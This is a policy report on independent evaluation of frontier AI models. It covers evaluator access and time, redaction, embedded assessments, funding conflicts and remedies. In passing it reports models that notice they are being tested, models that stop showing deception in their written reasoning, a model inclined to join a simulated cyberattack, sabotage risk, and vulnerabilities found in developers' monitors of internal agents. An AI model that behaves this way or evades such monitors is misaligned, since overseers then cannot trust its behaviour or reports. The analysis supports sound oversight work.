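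The same log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) therefore argues for controlled access to internals and proposes layered defences against hackers and dishonest insiders. A Google-supported study by RUSI (2026), a British security research institute, uses a matrix to match types of access to their security risks and proposes a common set of access tiers. One established precaution is to let evaluators run their analyses through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers.

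Developers also share varying amounts of information about the model. The most limited disclosure of internal test results is a simple assurance, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A description of the developer's methods lets an evaluator look for weaknesses, while full reports and transcripts let it check whether a low score reflected the model's lack of ability or a poor test.

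Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combine these elements into three Access Levels. They match the levels to three standards in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access:

| Access Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
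| 1 | Black-box, including reasoning and versions without safeguards | Minimal, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | State of the art | Significant jumps in ability |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | More innovative methods | Release decisions that depend on the results |

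The match is the researchers' interpretation, because the Code does not define the levels. They relied on public information about current practice, so developers may have granted more access privately. In January 2026, they considered Level 2 clearly achievable for developers, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a proprietary model.

How much confidence a reader should have in a finding depends on more than the auditors' access. Brundage and colleagues describe that confidence with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader examination of risks across the company. By AAL-4, auditors can rule out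 that the company has materially deceived them.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Even with excellent access to a model, an evaluator might therefore have to take the developer's word that customers will receive the same one.

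### Four days with Astra

A contract can let the developer's schedule limit testing time, as SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's Astra model shows. According to NPR, the two organisations agreed on five business days of testing before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and had four business days, spread over six calendar days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent evaluations. Under the standard, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

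The EU Code also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Under the January taxonomy, a four-day assessment is too short to meet even Access Level 1, whichever version of the model the evaluator receives. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that fail. They may find only obvious vulnerabilities.

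Suppose an evaluator plans a test in which a model spends several hours using biological software. On the first day, a fault in the setup ruins the results. The evaluator fixes the fault on the second day, repeats the test on the third, and has one day left to read the transcripts and write up the findings. With 16 more days, the evaluator could try a better harness, give the model a larger budget, and check whether any surprising success came from a flaw in the task.

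Lack of time, like other causes of weak elicitation, mainly makes reassuring results less reliable. But short tests can also exaggerate danger if the evaluator has no time to check apparent successes.

Some questions can be answered in less than a month. In about a week, SecureBio established that GPT-5.5 had a high level of biological knowledge, though not how well the model could use it. SecureBio had access from April 2 to April 9, 2026 (six weekdays), with the interface's filter for biological content switched off. The model exceeded all the expert human scores on fixed questions about biology. It also performed strongly on tasks that required it to act with software tools, but those results were less conclusive.

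As in the Astra case, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had little time, only about a week. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, blamed the companies' bargaining power and called for laws that specify how extensive evaluations must be.

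Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who starts 20 business days earlier may test something noticeably different from the final version. A longer evaluation also takes up staff time and may delay the release. The evaluator could begin with an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one, but the developer would still have to reserve time for those repeats.

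### From private report to publication

Once testing ends, the developer usually sees the findings before the public does. Its comments can correct mistakes, such as an error about which safeguards were active, but they can also weaken the report if the developer presents disagreements about interpretation as factual corrections. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest letting the developer publish its own response to any remaining disagreement. Readers can then compare the two accounts, which they cannot do if the parties negotiate a compromise in private.

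Redaction presents a similar problem. A biology report may contain details that would help someone make a weapon, and a developer may reasonably want to protect its trade secrets. Under its published principles for model assessment, SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but does not let them conceal poor performance or other unfavourable findings. It also states whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a redaction removed a technical detail or the main reason for doubting a model's safety. The same question arises over Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of the company's research speed.

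A developer's system card may mention an outside evaluation without much detail about how the evaluator reached its results. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's to prevent developers from taking its findings out of context, and it publishes corrections if it discovers an error or changes its mind. Brundage and colleagues want published conclusions to specify the conditions under which they hold, because a change to the model or its surrounding software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

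A contract may allow a developer to withdraw before publication. Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention such exit clauses as a way to limit reputational and legal risks. If evaluators complete ten assessments, three of them unfavourable, and developers withdraw from two of those three, the public sees eight reports. Only one of the eight (12.5%) is unfavourable, compared with 30% of all the assessments. Readers will know that the published reports are an incomplete sample only if someone announces the withdrawals. Otherwise, they cannot correct for the missing results, even if every published report is accurate.

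### What AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose

AEF-1 is meant to make these conditions visible. The standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations, and several evaluation organisations have adopted it voluntarily. SecureBio, which helped develop it, discloses who funded an assessment, or that it had no outside funding, along with other potential conflicts of interest. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.

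SecureBio also discloses which versions of the model it received and for how long. If its access was insufficient, it explains how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. Its reports identify the tests it ran, the software and settings it used, and the results, but may withhold dangerous information and protected intellectual property. The standard also calls for evaluators to have enough access to assess whatever the evaluation covers, and to keep control over their methods and conclusions.

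SecureBio has added its own precautions. It keeps part of each test private and compares the model's scores on the private questions and the others. A much lower score on the private questions could mean that the others had leaked into the model's training data. SecureBio does not share answers with developers, and it reports only summary scores so that developers cannot train a model to pass particular questions.

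The public knows about the missing day in the Astra assessment because of these disclosures, but they did not give SecureBio another day of testing. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor without expressly barring a competitor's control. He also doubts that the standard can deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access. An evaluator could therefore answer every question in AEF-1 and still leave out something a reader would want to know.

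### Developers' advice and evaluators' complaints

Developers and evaluators agree on much of what a good report should contain beyond a score. OpenAI wants evaluators to state the claim they are testing, describe the model and harness, give the budget, and explain how they checked for problems such as refusals, leaked answers and faulty tasks. It also gives evaluators access to models' reasoning when they need it to assess deception or evaluation awareness. METR and Apollo have used this access since GPT-5.

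The evaluators complain about conditions that a better report cannot fix. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report how much time they allowed the model, but it does not commit to a minimum testing period or a set amount of notice. OpenAI also says there that "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure". If a developer gives an evaluator too little time to try a stronger harness, the developer is partly responsible for that failure.

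The Frontier Model Forum likewise supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and describes it as a complement to the work of internal teams. This flexibility makes sense for a minor update to an old model, but it also lets the company whose model is being examined decide what is appropriate. Google DeepMind's framework is ambiguous in the same way. Incorporating external evaluations "as appropriate" could mean a few days with a public product or several weeks with an unreleased one.

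Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall". Evaluators could partly improve this themselves by always reporting their test conditions. Developers would have to grant more time and access, either voluntarily or because a government requires it.

### Working inside the developer

In most outside evaluations, evaluators examine a model through an interface, so they cannot establish whether the developer's staff respond to warnings about its own AI agents, or whether those agents have access to systems they do not need. In embedded assessments, evaluators work inside the developer to try to answer such questions.

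In September 2026, Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out seven choices that developers and evaluators must make when they design a commissioned evaluation. Their paper, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, focuses on the risks of AI that developers use in their own work.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal AI agents; their security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
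| How to gather information | Technical systems, staff, documents | All three, with access comparable to that of employees doing similar work |
| How long the assessment lasts | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
| When it takes place | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
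| What terms apply | Access rights, security rules, evaluator independence, legal protections | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing, a statement that the review occurred, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where to take serious concerns | No formal procedure, a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually a government body if these fail |

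Examining models throughout their development, as recommended, can reveal evidence that a test of the finished model might miss. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model explicitly mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model may also show signs of deception midway through training and then stop expressing them in its written reasoning. An evaluator with access to intermediate versions could notice the change and examine the training data that might have caused it.

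Developers' own checks have missed problems of this kind. Anthropic acknowledged that its reviews had missed some training environments that encouraged undesirable behaviour, and that it had not measured how effective those reviews were. Its automated alignment tests also did not detect severe misalignment in a research model with a strong tendency to take part in a simulated cyberattack.

The first two embedded assessments were much smaller than the GovAI proposal. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR thought some of them would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the company's Hugging Face incident. Even on site,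 they could not question the model involved or directly obtain the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

#### Security

Working on site can be safer than remote access because evaluators use the company's devices and do not have to send credentials or sensitive data over the internet. But it also exposes them to more secrets, some by accident. They may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or learn from an engineer how the company trains its models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend limiting evaluators' permissions, recording their activity, checking what they take out of the building, and keeping them away from unrelated work.

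Bank supervision provides precedents for embedding evaluators at a developer. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from an institution they supervised. The paper suggests similar waiting periods before embedded evaluators can join a developer's competitors.

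Such controls can affect the findings as well as protect the company. If a developer escorts evaluators and records whom they speak to, employees may be less willing to raise concerns they have not taken to management. A developer could also cite security to refuse a request for evidence when its real worry is embarrassment. The GovAI paper therefore proposes making access the default and requiring the developer to give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal.

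#### Legal exposure and staff time

A contract cannot guarantee that everything will stay private. An evaluator that discovers misconduct may have a legal duty to report it, or a court may order the release of its records. In one US case, a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A contract can require the evaluator to tell the developer about such a demand, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material.

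This gives developers a reason to refuse embedded assessments while they remain voluntary. A developer that invites close inspection may produce a report that a court can demand as evidence in a lawsuit, a risk its competitors can avoid by refusing inspection. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything damaging would provide no assurance. They point out that developers may also gain by showing that they respond well to criticism.

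A commissioned evaluation takes staff time on both sides. Developers need engineers, lawyers and security staff to arrange access, although much of this resembles preparing for a new employee. The burden may be heavier for evaluators because few organisations are qualified to do evaluations. Until they can recruit more people, staff who spend months inside one developer will be unavailable for pre-release tests elsewhere.

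## Does payment or access from the developer bias the findings, and what would reduce it?

Nobody has measured how much payment or access from a developer changes the findings of AI evaluations, but researchers have measured the effects of similar arrangements in other fields. In the best-studied case, inspectors whom factories chose and paid routinely reported that dirty factories were clean. Unlike those inspectors, some AI evaluators take no fee, but nearly all need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Changing who pays would therefore leave any bias from access in place.

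### How bias could enter

An evaluator can write a biased report without stating anything false, for example by picking an easier test, stopping the search for problems sooner, or calling a weakness minor. Every evaluation involves choices like these, so a reader can rarely tell from the report whether an incentive influenced them.

A fee is the most visible incentive, and it is most dangerous when the amount depends on the result. A fixed fee is safer because the evaluator keeps it whatever it finds, but the evaluator may still want more work from the developer. For example, an evaluator might earn $2 million per assessment and hope to do four more for the same developer. If a harsh report would cut the chance of getting that work from 90% to 60%, it would cost the evaluator an expected $2.4 million (0.3 × 4 × $2 million), more than the current fee. This incentive can exist without any threat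 from the developer, as long as the evaluator believes the developer prefers friendly reviewers.

Evaluators that work without a fee can still have to weigh how their findings will affect their access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio cannot know in advance how a harsh review would affect that decision, even if Anthropic ends up basing it purely on the quality of the work.

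Free computing is valuable to an organisation that runs large tests. METR uses developers' free tokens for general research and engineering as well as evaluations, so if a developer withdrew its tokens, METR could lose work unrelated to that developer.

An evaluator's other business with a developer may be worth more than the evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. That total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners on the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did.

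Personal ties to a developer include friendships, shares, a former job and the hope of a future one. Evaluators recruit from AI companies because many people with the right skills work there. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Bak-Coleman lists two recent cases of personal ties. One person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and a researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

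These incentives can also favour harsh findings. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, one of Goodfire's owners could benefit from harsh findings about a competitor, although the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

The developer can also bias the published evidence by influencing which findings appear. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That control would also let a company suppress criticism.

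### The Gujarat pollution audits

In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether changing auditors' incentives makes them more truthful (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit regular audits to the state regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

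The new system had four elements:

- Factories no longer chose their auditors, who instead received their assignments at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if these repeat measurements showed that their reports were accurate.

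Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so differences in honesty between firms don't fully explain the improvement.

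Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment gives a strong reason to distrust any system in which the inspected company chooses and pays the inspector. It is much harder to judge how large the effect would be in AI. A second visit can approximate a factory's true emissions, whereas two honest evaluators may get different scores from the same model because one tried harder. AI evaluators also publish under their own names and have reputations to protect, which may make them more careful than firms competing for routine audits. But Gujarat's factories had to admit an auditor, while AI developers can usually turn an evaluator away.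 Duflo and colleagues introduced the new arrangements as a package, so their result does not show that central payment would have worked without random assignment and repeat measurements.

### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has far more data on sponsorship, though most of it comes from comparing existing studies rather than from experiments. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers on the subject for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored studies would.

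Careless methods do not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and did better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83). A sponsor can also improve its chances of a favorable finding by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Part of the gap may not come from bias, since companies tend to pay for trials of products that already look promising.

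Drug companies often design the trials they pay for and analyse the data, so these trials resemble developers' own tests more than tests by an evaluator who controls its methods and text. As with drug trials, readers of commissioned AI evaluations can still check whether the evaluator chose a demanding comparison and whether the summary is more favourable than the results. The ratios from drug trials cannot be applied to AI. To estimate similar figures, researchers would need many commissioned and uncommissioned tests of the same models, but uninvited outsiders can rarely run the same tests.

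### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over who funds an AI test concerns mathematics rather than a dangerous ability. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take specialists hours or days. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. It had access to them and to all their solutions except 50, which Epoch arranged to hold back for its own checks. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI kept it from disclosing the company's role until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models.

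Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged in January 2025 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April scored about 10% when Epoch tested it.

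The lower score does not prove that OpenAI misused the answers, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Epoch also published a result that looked bad for its sponsor, which is some evidence of its independence. But outsiders who first read the December score did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. A funding notice would have let them take that into account.

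### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic disclosed from the start that it would pay its first embedded evaluator. Under the agreement it announced on September 18, 2026, staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

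Anthropic thinks that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times. The company had already proposed this in its Advanced AI Framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, but it is paying Accenture itself for now because it considers the work urgent.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in the models its evaluators will judge. It could lose business if a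 report frightened customers, even if Anthropic welcomed the criticism. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not acknowledge or address the potential conflict.

Accenture's size protects it to some extent. If Anthropic's planned minimum of $1 billion over five years all went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The agreement also allows Accenture to work for other developers and Anthropic to bring in other evaluators. But Enron's share of Andersen's revenue was similarly small, so how Accenture rewards its evaluators matters more than its size. Accenture could separate their pay and promotion from sales of Claude services and publish the arrangement.

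On the day of the announcement, signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wanted evaluators not to be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, not to do other significant business with such companies, and not to receive rewards that depend on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Payment from Anthropic would break the condition on rewards only if it depended on the findings.

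The signatories also asked for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that evaluators could count on after an unflattering report. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was among them, and the number of signatures later passed 200, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Several signatories lead or work for organisations that would gain influence if every company embedded evaluators, so their proposal needs careful examination, although its conditions would also restrict those organisations.

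The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out a similar test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to continue its work could struggle to meet the operational part, even if it has never charged a fee.

### METR's money and its critics

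METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid financial dependence on developers. It refuses fees from AI companies, as well as donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. This funding lets METR turn down an assignment on bad terms and still pay its staff. METR has acknowledged that it still depends on developers for access to their models.

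METR's critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence mainly because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit led by a former OpenAI researcher, and separated from it in 2023, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and her staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of METR's major donors are connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI.

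METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR could address the social ties by choosing different staff for an assessment, but only a contract or a law could give it authority that Anthropic could not revoke.

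The allegations about investors are harder to assess. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the writer Kevin Bass's claim that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund charities that support METR. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz said that a foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. METR's incomplete list of supporters names neither of the two charities in Bass's account, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Even if money did take this route, it would bias the findings only if METR's staff softened a report to protect the value of a donor's charitable holdings. That incentive seems weaker than the hope of keeping a client, though an outsider may reasonably want to know about the funding.

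In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether people would trust an inspector of oil companies with similar connections, and argues that public trust matters as well as actual influence. METR uses a comparable test for conflicts of interest, in which its staff consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. However, METR applies this test itself, and an outsider might reasonably prefer that someone else did.

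Critics disagree about which way these ties would bias METR. Friends at Anthropic and donors with Anthropic shares would give it reasons to reassure the public. Donors who believe AI could cause a catastrophe might be more impressed by alarming findings. The two influences could partly cancel out, but nobody has shown that they do.

### What invited evaluators can learn

Evaluators could avoid most of these conflicts by refusing all invitations, but they would lose access to unreleased models and to the engineers who monitor them. Anthropic defends its arrangements partly by arguing that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It can instead show that information to a few evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

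Invited reviewers have also published findings that the developers would not have chosen to advertise. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR reported in early November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, although Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. At OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. In October they published an account saying they had found several new vulnerabilities.

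These cases are strong evidence against the idea that invited evaluators simply write what the developer wants. They are weaker evidence about subtler bias, since nobody knows what the same evaluators would have written if their access had been guaranteed. The cases may also be atypical, because a developer that invites close scrutiny probably expects to withstand it, and the public does not see criticisms that an evaluator drops before publication.

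### What each remedy would change

Most proposals deal with some of the routes by which bias could enter and leave others open.

| Remedy | Incentives it would weaken | Incentives it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Fees and repeat work paid for by one developer | Dependence on access and free computing; personal ties |
| Assignment by a neutral body | The hope that a friendly report will win the next job | Dependence on access; ties to the industry as a whole |
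| Repeat checks | Any incentive to misreport a result that others can reproduce | Pressure on judgement, wording and scope |
| Licensed verification organisations | Other business and investments, if the licence forbids them | Fees and repeat work, if developers still choose |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Developers' power to refuse access | Competition for premiums; indifference to losses above the policy limit |
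| Rotation | Repeat work from one developer | The fee itself; the hope of work from other developers |
| Cooling-off periods | The hope of a job with the developer | Friendships and donors' investments |

#### Pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors, so a company that disliked a report could not punish the assessors by withholding their next fee.

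The main objection is that the companies would still share an interest in gentle assessments and could all reduce their contributions if the fund kept supporting harsh ones. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Government funding would too, but a government may want its own AI industry to look safe, and its spending can change after an election. None of these arrangements would give evaluators access to a model that its developer wanted to keep closed.

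#### Assignment by a neutral body

If someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator, as in Gujarat, evaluators no longer win work by having a reputation for leniency. This would be difficult in AI because so few organisations have the skills. If three could assess biological risks and two had ties to the developer, only one would be eligible, so a random draw would be pointless. Developers would also have to give sensitive information to evaluators they had not vetted. A neutral body could keep a list for each specialty of organisations that had passed security checks and draw from it, but each list would have to be long enough to leave more than one eligible organisation.

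#### Repeat checks

A second team could repeat a random sample of evaluations and compare the results. If it repeated one in five and detected every distorted result among them, an evaluator would lose on average by distorting a result whenever the penalty was more than five times the gain. The penalty could be the loss of future assignments, if a neutral body controlled them.

It is hard to tell whether a result is distorted, because a second team with a better set-up may get a higher score from the same model without anyone having been dishonest. For a fair comparison, the developer would have to preserve the version of the model that the first team tested, and the first team would have to record its settings and budget in detail. Repeating the test is a good way to check a claim that a model solved 12 of 50 tasks, but it is much less useful for a claim that the remaining risk is "very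 low", which depends more on the evaluator's judgement.

#### Licensed verification organisations

Under another group of proposals, the state would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to certify that developers met them. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five such organisations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire them. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than a government agency and can update their standards faster.

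LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A lenient certifier would attract customers until the state revoked its licence. But the reason for using private certifiers is that the state lacks expertise, and it would need much of that expertise to detect leniency. Assigning certifiers at random would fix part of this, but only for developers required to be certified. A law requiring audits, such as Illinois's, does not by itself settle who should choose the auditor.

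#### Liability insurers

LawAI prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to commission demanding tests. Compulsory insurance would also be one of the few remedies to give outsiders power over access, because an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that kept the insurer's evaluators out. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a voluntary version, in which developers pay lower premiums if they undergo credible assessments.

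The main objection is that insurance works best for frequent, limited and largely separate losses, such as car accidents. Insurers have little history for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, and one event could produce claims worldwide at once. An insurer whose liability stops at $1 billion also has no financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a $1 trillion one. Insurers might therefore do more to improve evidence about ordinary cyberattacks than about the dangers that worry many frontier AI researchers most. Before they could help with either, the law would have to make clear when a developer is liable.

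#### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Koivula and Tlaie would also make an assessor give up a client after a set period, as companies listed in the United Kingdom must change auditors. In the earlier example of the $2 million assessments, the expected loss from being harsh would fall from $2.4 million to $0.6 million if the evaluator could do only one more job for the developer. But each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems again, and such knowledge helped METR find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. Some of that knowledge could be kept if the people leading the assessments changed more often than the evaluating organisation did.

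Cooling-off periods could address the influence of job offers by barring evaluators from joining a developer for a year after assessing it, and could keep former employees from assessing the company they have just left. Medical journals often rely on disclosure instead. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal *PNAS* considers interests from the previous 48 months relevant. AEF-1's employment check, by comparison, covers only current jobs. The main objection to an outright ban is that experts are scarce and many would rather not give up the best-paid jobs in their field. A partial rule may be more practical. US heart associations let a specialist with a relevant commercial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An evaluator could let a former employee explain a developer's systems but not decide the report's conclusions.

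#### Publication terms

Even with these changes, a developer could keep an unwelcome report private if its contract allowed it. Some recent agreements limit this power. Under Anthropic's terms, METR can publish without approval, and it can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what the company removed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

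Apollo's terms still give OpenAI some influence over evidence from its staff. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Evaluators and developers could also announce every assessment before it begins, so that a missing report would be obvious.

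## What happened when outside reviewers disagreed with the developer?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about the dangers of its models. Each time, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low or very low, even where it thought Anthropic had argued the point badly. The most consequential disagreement, in November 2026, was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had seen far more evidence on that question than Anthropic let it publish.

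### Sabotage: October 2025 and March 2026

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act against its intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". The report was practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would miss. Anthropic also argued that its conclusion would hold for future models within a stated range, which made any mistake more serious. METR accepted the conclusion, but warned that its review methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game them.

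In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The version it received included five passages that were not public. METR also used its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete, and early results from tests it had not yet released, so it did not depend entirely on what Anthropic chose to show it. It reviewed both the report of February 11 and a revision dated March 3, and told readers to rely on its review of the February version, the one it had first received. A review of the revision alone would not have shown readers what Anthropic had needed to fix.

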